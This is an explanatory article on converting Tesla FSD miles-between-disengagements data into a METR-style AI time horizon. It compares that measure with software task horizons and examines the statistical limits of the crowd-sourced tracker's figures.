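# Miles between human interventions as a time horizon for self-driving cars

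## What a time horizon and a disengagement measure

Miles between human interventions measures how far an automated car travels before a person has to take over. Companies that test these cars, regulators who license them and owners who log their own trips have all tracked some version of it. They divide the miles driven under automation by the number of takeovers, so a larger result means the car needs help less often.

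Since 2025 the measure has also been used to compare progress in driving with progress in other fields. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI systems can do and tracks their progress in software by their "time horizon", which is roughly the length of task that a system can complete. When METR looked for the same quantity in other fields, the nearest equivalent in driving was the time between takeovers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reported slower growth in driving than in software or mathematics. The usefulness of this comparison depends on what each measure counts.

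### The 50% time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with 50% probability. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task. It serves as a proxy for difficulty, on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are usually harder for machines too.

One of their tasks asks for a short Python program that converts data from one layout to another. Whoever does the task has to infer the conversion rules from example files. To find the task's length, the researchers timed professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, recorded their screens, and paid bonuses for finishing and for beating the other participants' times. They then took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than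 it would an ordinary average. Two successes of 40 and 80 minutes, for example, would give about 57 minutes. For the conversion program, the result was 56 minutes.

AI systems then attempted the same task with the same instructions, about eight times each, and an automatic scorer marked every run as a pass or a fail. The researchers did this for 170 tasks, from single decisions that take a second to projects of around 30 hours, and plotted each system's success rate against human time. Through those points they fitted a falling S-shaped curve, which comes to:

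p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each system. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its chance of completing the 56-minute program was slightly better than even according to the curve. Its 80% horizon was only about 15 minutes. A β of about 1 reproduces both figures and implies that doubling the length of a task doubles the odds of failure, so the model would complete a two-hour task about one time in three.

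These are averages over many tasks, and success varies a good deal from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR publishes no 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. That gap is tolerable for software but not for a car, which needs far better than a 50% chance of completing a trip.

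The human times used for the scale are somewhat imprecise too. METR's participants start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR lacked usable human timings for 29% of a later suite of 228 tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead. They also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

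A time horizon describes how difficult a task is. The most common mistake is to read "time" as how long a system can work unattended, an interpretation METR rejects. AI systems typically finish the tasks they pass several times faster than people do, so a system with a one-hour horizon might complete the conversion program in ten minutes. Running all night without achieving anything would not increase a system's horizon.

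METR is still extending the scale. By May 2026 it was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. It published its next results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review.

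### Takeovers, and which of them count

A disengagement occurs when the system or the person supervising it switches off automated driving. The system may hand back control because it has detected a fault or met conditions it cannot handle. The person may take control because they see that the car has done something wrong or is about to.

The *FSD Community Tracker*, a website that pools records from Tesla owners, defines which driver actions count as takeovers. Turning the steering wheel counts if the car was leaving its lane or heading for a collision. Braking counts if the car was slowing too late or moving off when it should have waited. Pressing the accelerator counts if the car had braked hard for no reason and might be hit from behind. Lightly tapping the accelerator to get a hesitant car moving does not count, nor does using the turn signal. The tracker labels these last two "intervention",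 although in ordinary speech that word would cover all of these actions.

A critical disengagement is one that the reporter judges was needed for safety, such as to avoid a crash or to stop the car running a red light. The rest concern navigation, courtesy or comfort. For example, the car was in the wrong lane for its turn, or the driver wanted to let someone in or disliked how the car was handling a merge. Regulators have encountered the same distinction in the records of professional test fleets, for which California had its own legal definition of a disengagement. The California Department of Motor Vehicles cited "intensive overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations" when it explained why it wanted to replace disengagement reports.

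Suppose an owner lets the car drive 60 miles across a city and its suburbs, at an average of 30 miles an hour, and keeps this log:

| Mile | What the car does | What the driver does | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stays in the through lane before a left turn | Steers into the turning lane | Non-critical disengagement |
| 24 | Carries on past a van waiting to pull out | Brakes to let the van in | Non-critical disengagement |
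| 35 | Hesitates at a green light | Taps the accelerator | Intervention; automation stays on |
| 47 | Approaches a red light without slowing | Brakes hard | Critical disengagement |

The log lists three disengagements, one of them critical, so the car drove 20 miles per disengagement and 60 miles per critical disengagement. Both figures are correct, but anyone who quotes one without its label can be wrong by a factor of three.

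The larger figure also depends on the driver's judgement. If the owner had thought the van was about to pull out anyway, and had marked that braking as critical, miles per critical disengagement would have dropped from 60 to 30 with no change in the car. No one knows what would have happened at mile 47 if the driver had waited another second, and the car might have braked late and stopped at the line. A nervous driver and a relaxed one can produce quite different records from the same software on the same street.

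### Who watches the road

What a takeover means depends on who is expected to make it. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineers' standards body SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The 2021 revision named Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems", as the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported, and kept "automated driving systems" for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4 the car must reach a safe state by itself if something goes wrong, but only within the conditions it was built for. Level 5 removes that restriction.

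Most of the public mileage figures come from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system. "Supervised" means that the owner must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The owner is an ordinary customer with no special training, and is usually on the way somewhere. California's rules for autonomous vehicles apply to systems designed for Levels 3, 4 or 5 (California DMV, 2026). They don't cover driver assistance, so the public record of owners' takeovers depends largely on what owners choose to log.

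Testing with a safety driver looks similar to a bystander. A person sits at the wheel and takes over when needed, but that person is trained and has no other job than supervising the car. The car is also meant to drive without the person eventually. Under rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026, manufacturers must start with a safety driver and then progress to driverless testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Zoox, owned by Amazon, both went through this stage and still use safety drivers for some of their testing.

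In driverless operation, no person in the vehicle is responsible for taking over. Waymo's robotaxis carry paying passengers this way, and Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, reported that police in California could now cite the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Zoox built a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over. Such cars can still get help remotely. The SAE vocabulary separates remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises or instructs the car without steering it, from remote driving, in which that person steers it. Neither produces a disengagement of the kind logged above, so a fleet with nobody at the wheel needs some other count.

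Miles between interventions also depend on where the miles were driven. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a system is designed to drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature designed for freeway traffic jams and another designed for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the 2026 rules also let the department limit the locations, speeds and weather in which a manufacturer's cars drive, and the size of its fleet.

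A hundred miles without a takeover on a dry, empty freeway is weaker evidence of skill than the same distance through a wet city centre at rush hour. Waymo and Zoox confine their passenger services to areas they have prepared for. Tesla owners can use FSD (Supervised) on a far wider range of roads, but they choose when to turn it on, and METR concedes that its driving figures may be too favourable if people use the system only where they know it works well.

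### An hour on the road as an hour-long task

METR connects the two measures by assuming that an hour driven without a disengagement counts as success at an hour-long task. It doesn't need to hire and time professionals, because a human driver would take about an hour to cover the same route. A car's 50% time horizon is the duration of a drive that it has an even chance of completing without a disengagement. METR estimates this from the average distance between disengagements, using assumed speeds and a conversion formula. It used Tesla's figures because Waymo, which it noted was probably far ahead, does not publish the necessary data.

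At 30 miles an hour, the 60-mile drive described earlier makes two hour-long tasks. The second is a failure whether we count every disengagement or only critical ones, because it includes the red light. The first, which includes the wrong lane and the van, fails only if every disengagement counts. The choice of which disengagements to count, which tripled the mileage, therefore also determines what counts as success.

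Driving also differs from software in how fast the system works. A coding system may finish an hour-long task in minutes, so its time horizon is a poor guide to how long it can work alone, and METR warns against reading it that way. A car has to move at the speed of traffic, so the same number measures both the difficulty of the task and the time without human help. A car's time horizon can therefore be read almost literally as how long it can drive alone.

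METR counts solving a thousand one-hour math problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work splits easily into independent pieces. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A drive across town is a continuous trip to a destination, but it is also a series of junctions, merges and lane changes that the car handles one after another. An hour of driving could therefore count as one hour-long task or as many short ones.

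## Turning miles between disengagements into a time horizon

In a short appendix to its July 2025 comparison of domains, METR described how it converted Tesla owners' mileage into a time horizon. The calculation has four steps, and the last depends on an assumption about how failures are spread over a drive.

### From miles to hours

METR first dropped the versions of Tesla's software that owners had driven for only a few city or highway miles. It did not state a cut-off, but having one makes sense because small samples are unreliable. If a version has failed only four times, chance could easily have made that two or six, which would double the average distance between failures or cut it by a third. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a blog analysis of the tracker's data up to mid-2026, describes a later example. Version 14.1 appeared to drive about 9,300 miles per critical disengagement, based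 on a handful of early-access drives. Version 14.2, which went out to far more cars, drove about 1,600.

Next, METR gave city and highway miles equal weight. Suppose a version drives 200 miles per failure in the city and 600 on the highway. Owners who do nine-tenths of their driving on highways would record 500 miles per failure, and owners who do nine-tenths in the city would record 214, with the same software. To remove this effect, imagine 600 miles of each. The car fails three times in the city and once on the highway, which makes four failures in 1,200 miles, or 300 miles per failure. (Simply averaging 200 and 600 gives 400, which is too high because it ignores how much faster failures build up in the city.)

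The third step converts miles into time. METR assumed speeds of 30 miles an hour in the city and 60 on the highway. The 300 miles are split evenly, so the 150 city miles take 5 hours and the 150 highway miles take 2.5. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is therefore 7.5 hours, at an average of 40 miles an hour.

This step also narrows the gap between highway and city driving. In this example, the highway is three times as safe as the city per mile but only one and a half times as safe per hour (10 hours between failures versus 6.7), because the car drives twice as fast on the highway.

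Finally, METR multiplied the MTBF by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693), which gives a 50% time horizon of 5.2 hours.

### Why the mean is multiplied by ln 2

METR assumed a constant failure rate, so a car that has driven for five hours without trouble is exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just set off. Let M be the MTBF, and divide a drive of length t into n equal slices. If the slices are short, the chance of failing in any one of them is about t/(nM). To finish the drive the car has to get through all n, which has a probability of (1 − t/(nM))^n. As the slices get thinner, this approaches

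S(t) = exp(−t/M)

where S(t) is the chance of reaching time t without a failure. Setting S(t) to one half gives t = M ln 2.

The 50% horizon is shorter than the MTBF because a few very long runs raise the average. Under this curve, only 37% of runs last as long as the MTBF.

For any other chance of success p, the horizon is −M ln p. With an MTBF of 7.5 hours, the 80% horizon is 1.7 hours and the 99% horizon is about 4.5 minutes. So a car with an even chance of driving for five hours unaided has about a 1% chance of needing its driver within the first five minutes.

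The assumed speeds and ln 2 multiply every version's horizon by the same factor, so they don't affect the doubling time of about 20 months that METR fitted. They do affect comparisons between the length of a driving horizon and the length of a software one.

### Compared with METR's software curve

METR's usual curve for software has a different shape. When METR knows only an AI system's overall score on a benchmark, it assumes a slope of 0.6, the average from its software tasks. With this slope, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) by e^0.6, or about 1.8. This corresponds to a β of about 0.87 in the formula given earlier for the S-shaped curve.

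If the failure rate is constant, doubling the length of a drive squares the chance of success. A 50% chance becomes 25%, which triples the odds of failure from 1:1 to 3:1. For very short drives, doubling the length only about doubles the odds of failure.

The two curves therefore have the same midpoint but different spreads. On the software curve, the 50% horizon is about five times as long as the 80% horizon, which matches what Kwa and colleagues found across the systems they tested. On the driving curve, it is 3.1 times as long. The table applies both ratios to a 50% horizon of 5.2 hours.

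| Chance of no failure | Longest drive, constant failure rate | Longest drive, logistic curve with slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 90% | 47 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 80% | 1.7 hours | 1.0 hours |
| 50% | 5.2 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 25% | 10.4 hours | 18.5 hours |

Assuming a constant rate makes the car look more reliable on short trips and less reliable on long ones. The difference in time horizon is modest between 50% and 80% reliability but reaches a factor of three at 99%, which is closer to the level that matters for a car.

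METR could not have fitted its software curve directly to the driving data. With a β below 1, the logistic curve has such a long tail that the mean time to failure is infinite, so a 50% horizon can't be calculated from a mean. Fitting a slope would also require success rates for drives of different lengths, but a mean distance between disengagements is a single number. METR acknowledged that it had no slope for driving but considered this less of a problem than elsewhere, because mean time between failures (MTBF) is already a valid measure.

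The software curve also has problems, some of which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes. AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, then the system with the longest horizon, by recalculating its results as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. With the driving formula, removing a failure always makes the horizon longer, because the formula has only one number to fit.

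That simplicity also makes the 99% driving horizon look better established than it is. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon for software would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them flawed. The 4.5 minutes in the driving example comes from extending a curve, without any such test. Researchers could use drive-by-drive logs to test it by counting how many drives include a takeover in the first five minutes.

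### Ord's half-life for AI systems

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at the University of Oxford, argued that AI agents also fail at a constant rate during software tasks. He began with METR's results, asking why a system that can complete an eight-hour task should fail at a 16-hour one if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row.

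His explanation is that a long task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them means failing the task. If the chance of failing is the same for each minute the task would take a person, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. A system with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The steps don't have to be equally long or hard. The chance of getting through an hour of work is the same whether it is one 60-minute task or six 10-minute ones.

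Ord drew exponential curves through METR's results for six AI systems and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, even though his have one adjustable number instead of two. His model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The measured figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data. The model would also explain why Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time for both horizons. If the failure rate halves every seven months, the horizon for any given success rate doubles in seven months.

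People did not fit the model as well. They succeeded about half the time on METR's tasks at an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from their mistakes, but he noted that the human results combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

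The main reply is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a curve that allows the rate to change. The rate declined for every AI system in the data. For a given 50% horizon, AI systems should therefore do better on long tasks than the half-life model implies and worse on short ones, so their 99% horizons are probably shorter than Ord first estimated.

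A falling failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that a system becomes more reliable as it works. Ord noted in his first paper that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. The hard tasks would then produce most of the early failures, and the systems still running after several hours would mostly be working on easy ones. The average failure rate would fall even if the rate within each task never changed.

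There is evidence that tasks vary this much. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated that a task one standard deviation harder for AI systems than the average task of its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. The 80% horizon then depends heavily on whether it refers to a task of average difficulty or to one picked at random. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was about 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and less than one minute for a random task. A statistician who works with METR disputed the size of this gap, replying that his own model, which also allowed for such variation, gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones.

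### When the failure rate is not constant

Roads differ in difficulty, just as software tasks do. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* gives the tracker's figures for miles per critical disengagement by state, including 345 in California, 2,524 in Texas and 80 in Oregon. Owners in some states, such as Nevada, had reported no critical disengagements. At face value, the car goes about seven times as far between critical disengagements in Texas as in California, but some of the differences between states may reflect which owners volunteer to log their drives.

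Suppose that half of all miles are driven under Californian conditions and half under Texan ones, all at 40 miles an hour. The combined average is 607 miles, or 15.2 hours, per failure, which gives a 50% horizon of 10.5 hours under METR's formula. But each drive takes place in only one state. Averaging the two states' survival curves shows that half of all drives would last more than 14 hours, so the formula understates the 50% horizon by a quarter. It gets the 99% horizon almost exactly right, at about nine minutes, because few drives in either state have failed by then and the average failure rate still applies.

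Differences between drivers have the same effect, as does weather that makes a whole trip harder. About three-quarters of the tracker's individual records for version 14 contain no critical disengagement, so all the failures behind the average come from the remaining quarter. This must be partly because some owners logged few miles, so it doesn't show that the others were worse drivers or had worse roads.

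Failures can also cluster within a drive. A badly marked set of roadworks might force three takeovers in two minutes. If every failure in the earlier example came in a group of three, the car would still average 300 miles per failure, but the groups would be 900 miles apart on average. Its 50% horizon would be nearly 16 hours instead of 5.2. Clustering by road, by driver or within a drive makes the true 50% horizon longer than METR's formula implies for the same average.

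The effect on the doubling time is less clear. If failures cluster similarly from one version to the next, the clustering lengthens every horizon by about the same proportion and the growth rate doesn't change. But if a new version fixes only the failures at roadworks, the average distance between failures could rise a great deal while most drives stay the same.

### Speeds and the length of a drive

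The assumed speeds are the easiest part of the conversion to check. If city traffic moves at 20 miles an hour instead of 30, the 150 city miles in the example take seven and a half hours instead of five. The MTBF rises to 10 hours and the 50% horizon to 6.9 hours, both a third longer, even though the car makes just as many mistakes per mile.

This result is odd for a measure of ability, but it follows from defining difficulty by human time. A person would take longer to make the same trip in slow traffic, so the trip counts as a longer task. Likewise, an hour in a motorway queue counts as much as an hour of city junctions. METR's equal weighting of city and highway miles matters less. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* puts the city's share of tracked miles at about 62%, and using that share in the example would lower the horizon only from 5.2 hours to 5.0.

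Deciding where a drive begins and ends is harder. An early mistake on a software task can spoil everything after it, but after a disengagement, the driver usually sorts out the problem and switches the system back on. The 50 minutes of driving before the takeover still got the passengers most of the way.

The drives are also much shorter than the horizons. For version 13.2, the tracker recorded 444 miles per critical disengagement and no critical disengagement on 96.5% of drives. If failures are independent and the drives are about equally long, those figures imply an average drive of about 16 miles, or 24 minutes at METR's speeds. A horizon of 5.2 hours is as long as 13 such drives.

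If the failure rate is constant, 13 short drives totalling five hours are exactly as hard as one five-hour journey, so joining them up does not distort the horizon. In practice, a trip across a city may be hardest at its two ends, where the car has to pull out of a parking space or find the right entrance. The 13 short drives include 13 arrivals, while the five-hour journey includes only one. A car that failed mainly on arrival could therefore have a short measured horizon and still be very good at long journeys.

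For most owners, the chance of completing an ordinary trip without a disengagement is probably more useful than a horizon. The tracker reports this directly as a share of drives. That share isn't on METR's scale, so it can't be compared with the length of a software task.

### Critical disengagements or all of them

METR wrote that it used the mean distance between "disengagements" but did not specify whether it counted all of them or only the critical ones. The tracker records both, and the choice affects the horizon more than anything else in the conversion.

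The tracker's results for three versions of the software show by how much. For each version, *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* gives the miles per critical disengagement, the share of drives with no critical disengagement, and the share with no disengagement of any kind. If failures are independent and drives are of similar length, the two shares show how much more common disengagements of all kinds are than critical ones. For version 13.2, the shares were 96.5% and 80.2%. Taking minus the natural logarithm of each gives 0.036 critical disengagements per drive and 0.22 of all kinds, about six times as many. Version 13.2 drove 444 miles per critical disengagement, so it drove about 72 miles per disengagement of any kind.

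The horizons below use METR's factor of ln 2 and an average speed of 40 miles an hour. They are approximate because they omit METR's reweighting of city and highway miles.

| Version | Drives with no critical disengagement | Drives with no disengagement | 50% horizon, critical only | 50% horizon, all disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2 | 96.5% | 80.2% | 7.7 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 14.2 | 98.9% | 83.1% | 28 hours | 1.7 hours |
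| 14.3 | 99.0% | 64.5% | 30 hours | 0.7 hours |

Version 13.2 was already in use when METR published its comparison. Counting every disengagement gives this version a horizon in the same range as the 50 to 200 minutes that METR reported for software, mathematics and science questions, but counting only the critical ones puts it well above that range.

The choice can also change the direction of the trend. Between versions 13.2 and 14.3, the horizon based on critical disengagements roughly quadrupled, while the horizon based on all disengagements fell by almost half. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* attributes the fall to one faulty release, 14.3.2, which brought back navigation errors and braking for no reason, and finds signs of recovery in the next release. Critical disengagements remained about as rare as before, so owners were taking over more often for reasons they did not consider dangerous.

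Neither the count of all disengagements nor the count of critical ones is the obvious equivalent of failure on a software task. Solutions to METR's software tasks have to meet a set standard, so a program that does the wrong thing fails even if it does no harm. By that standard, a car that misses its turn has also failed, which favours counting every disengagement. But some drivers take over out of courtesy or impatience, when the car would have completed the trip without them. Counting only critical disengagements excludes those cases, but it also excludes missed turns.

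## How the crowd-sourced Tesla tracker produces its figures

Tesla has never published how far its cars drive between takeovers, so almost every public figure for FSD (Supervised) comes from owners who record their own drives for the FSD Community Tracker. Elias Martinez, one of the first owners to test the software, hosts the site. Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*, called its data the most sophisticated and reliable public data on Tesla's system. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has twice shared the tracker's figures approvingly.

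### From a drive to a record

Contributors log problems on the car's touchscreen as they happen and upload the entries later. Hetzner reports that the site's charts update every three hours and that weekly recognition for the top contributors makes the work something of a friendly competition.

The reporting app also has an icon for problems the driver noticed but let pass. The *FSD Community Tracker* lists these as "other events" and leaves them out of the count of disengagements. A mistake may therefore have no effect on the average if the driver doesn't intervene.

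The driver also decides whether a takeover was critical. CleanTechnica's *Where Tesla FSD Still Fails (One 10-Mile Case)* (2024) describes a trip to a restaurant five miles from the owner's home. At an intersection where only the left lane went straight, the car chose the right lane and tried to cut in front of 20 cars. The owner took over to avoid being rude, turned right and had to find another route. Three miles later, the car stayed in the centre lane too long and missed the turn into the restaurant.

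Under the tracker's definitions, the takeover at the intersection would be non-critical, and the missed turn wouldn't count at all if the owner let the car continue. The trip would therefore have raised the car's miles per critical disengagement, even though the car made two mistakes in five miles.

By mid-2026 the tracker held records from only 387 testers, while Tesla had about 1.5 million cars in North America with its newer onboard computer. Many early users were also not typical drivers, because during part of the testing period owners had to request the software and reach a minimum Safety Score, Tesla's in-app rating of how carefully a person drives. The website Not a Tesla App reported that Tesla was admitting those who scored 95 or more.

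Newer apps can measure the distance automatically. Tessie's *Self-Driving tracking* describes an app that reads the distance driven under FSD directly from cars with version 14. BASENOR's *Teslascope Launches Public FSD Metrics Dashboard for V14.3.1* reports that another service has opened a public dashboard. More accurate mileage would help, but the intervention count still depends on a person's opinion of what would have happened without the takeover.

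### From records to an average

Tesla releases many small updates, which the tracker groups into versions. A version's average can therefore fall because owners drive more miles on its worst release, even if no release gets worse. In 2025, owners had driven about 40,000 miles on one release of version 13.2, called 13.2.9, at 342 miles per critical disengagement, according to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data*. The other 13.2 releases had averaged over 500 miles per critical disengagement, across more than 50,000 miles. Those figures imply about 117 critical disengagements on 13.2.9 and about 100 on the other releases, or roughly 415 miles per critical disengagement for the whole version.

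Most of the figures below come from the same blog analysis as the earlier state-by-state figures. Its author downloaded them from the database behind the tracker's charts. The analysis is a personal post that has not been reviewed, but it covers more versions than any news report. For versions 10 and 11, it gives figures only for the release with the most data.

| Version | Miles per critical disengagement, all roads | City only |
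|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 | not given |
| 11.4.4 | 208 | not given |
| 12.3 | 177 | 121 |
| 12.5 | 273 | 129 |
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 |
| All of version 14, June 2026 | 1,950 | not given |

The figure for a single release can differ greatly from the average for its version. Electrek's *Tesla declares victory on autonomy roadmap, but we see something big missing* gives an average of 109 miles for all the version 11 releases together, which is about half the figure for 11.4.4.

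Tesla has since released newer versions than those in the table. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, reported in late August that a car running version 14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly hit a train, according to its driver. The tracker counts a takeover to avoid a train as one critical disengagement, the same as a takeover to avoid running a stop sign on an empty street.

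The city column exists because Tesla used older software on highways until late 2024. Some of the tracker's charts leave out highway miles to show only the newer system.

The two columns also limit how much of the driving can have been in cities. Version 14.2 has one critical disengagement per 1,642 miles overall and one per 696 city miles. Even if every one happened in a city, only about 696 of each 1,642 miles, or 42%, could have been city miles. The blog analysis gives a 62% city share for all tracked miles, which can't hold for this version unless the two columns come from different sets of drives. The share for Tesla's whole fleet is closer to 42%. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reported in autumn 2026 that owners had driven 16.7 billion miles with FSD, including more than 6.6 billion in cities, or about 40%.

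The tracker also reports "Estimated distance with no disengagements", which is easy to misread. To calculate it, the tracker subtracts one mile from the total distance for each disengagement, then expresses the result as a percentage of the total. A car that needs help five times in 100 miles therefore scores 95%, even though it averages a takeover every 20 miles.

### How much a few events can show

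An average based on a handful of events can change a lot when one more occurs. If a version has driven 9,263 miles with one critical disengagement, its average is 9,263 miles per critical disengagement. A second disengagement the next morning would cut the average to about 4,600 miles, even though the software had not changed.

To measure this uncertainty, assume again that failures are independent and happen at a constant rate. The number of failures in a given distance then follows a Poisson distribution. If the true average is M miles, the expected number in 9,263 miles is λ = 9,263/M, and the chance of seeing exactly k failures is

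P(k) = λ^k e^(−λ) / k!

A 95% interval leaves out values of M, the true average number of miles between failures, that would make the observed count surprisingly low or high. If M were about 1,660 miles, we would expect 5.6 failures in 9,263 miles and would see one or none only 2.5% of the time. If M were 366,000 miles, we would expect 0.025 failures and would see at least one only 2.5% of the time. One failure in 9,263 miles is therefore compatible with an M of about 1,700 to 366,000 miles.

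The interval narrows as failures accumulate. The next table shows it for a version with an observed average of 1,000 miles.

| Critical disengagements recorded | Miles driven | 95% interval for the true average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 180 to 39,500 miles |
| 5 | 5,000 | 430 to 3,080 miles |
| 20 | 20,000 | 650 to 1,640 miles |
| 100 | 100,000 | 820 to 1,230 miles |

These intervals are too narrow for the tracker, because its failures cluster by driver and by road. A hundred takeovers by one owner at the same awkward junction provide much less information about the software than a hundred spread across many drivers and roads.

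Early figures have often changed as more miles came in. In 2024, Electrek reported that version 12.5 averaged 331 miles per critical disengagement over only 1,591 miles, which implies about five events. By early 2025, Electrek reported an average of 183 miles for all the 12.5 releases. With only five events in the early figure, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

### The version 14 spike

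Version 14 began reaching owners in October 2025. After just over 4,000 miles, it was averaging 732 miles per critical disengagement, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding*. Electrek had expected 800 to 1,200.

The tracker's figure for version 14.1 reached 9,263 miles, about 20 times the figure for version 13.2. Tesla then sent version 14.2 to every North American car with its newer computer, along with a 30-day free trial. Version 14.2 averaged 1,642 miles, and 14.3 later averaged 1,750.

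Gordon Johnson, an analyst at the investment research firm GLJ Research, called this a collapse. He posted on X in 2026 that the city figure had fallen from 4,109 miles in October 2025 to 809 after the release of 14.2, and he asked why federal regulators were allowing the system on public roads. His figure of 809 is higher than the 696 in the table, probably because he read the chart on a different date.

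The blog analysis tested three possible explanations: newcomers were taking over more often, the software had worsened, or the peak was a chance result of a small sample.

To test the effect of newcomers, the author removed everyone who had logged fewer than 50 miles. The share of drives without a critical disengagement changed by no more than half a percentage point for any version, and not at all for 14.2 or 14.3. The author concluded that newcomers were not to blame. But someone on a free trial can drive 50 miles in a few days, so this filter doesn't separate experienced users from beginners. It also made more difference to version 14.1 than the author acknowledged, reducing the share of drives with a critical disengagement from 0.6% to 0.2%.

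The author compared the same people's results on versions 13 and 14 to find out whether the software had become worse. Only 17 of the 387 testers had usable figures for both versions. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points on average, and 12 of the 17 improved or held steady. If each person were equally likely to do better or worse, at least 12 would do better about 7% of the time, so this is modest evidence of improvement.

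These 17 people are also an odd sample, because the author could calculate rates only for testers who had at least one critical disengagement on each version. A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't test Johnson's claim, which was about a fall from version 14.1 to 14.2. The author compared version 13 with version 14 as a whole, and owners could have done better on version 14 than on version 13 but worse on 14.2 than on 14.1.

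The author favoured the third explanation, that 14.1's figure came from a handful of unusually clean early drives, and wrote in support that the version's 95% interval is very wide. However, the chart's code draws the interval from 9,138 to 9,388 miles, less than 1.5% either side of the average. A Poisson interval that narrow would require about 21,000 critical disengagements over 195 million miles. The limits are hard-coded, and the code doesn't show how the author obtained them, so the chart doesn't support the claim that the interval is wide.

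The small number of critical disengagements may explain much of the fall. If version 14.1 had only one, its true average could have been far below 9,263 miles. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If 14.1 were no better than 14.2, owners should have recorded five or six critical disengagements in 9,263 miles, and there was only about a 2% chance that they would record one or none. However, Johnson chose the highest point of a changing figure, which makes a lucky extreme more likely, and the early-access drivers may have had easier roads.

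The October report is harder to explain this way. Owners had already recorded five or six critical disengagements, an average of one every 732 miles over 4,000 miles. If those stayed in the data, raising the average to 9,263 miles would have taken at least 46,000 miles of driving. Five events over that distance would put the true average between about 4,000 and 28,500 miles, well above the figure for 14.2. In that case, contributors did take over less often on 14.1 than on 14.2, whether because of the software, their roads or their habits.

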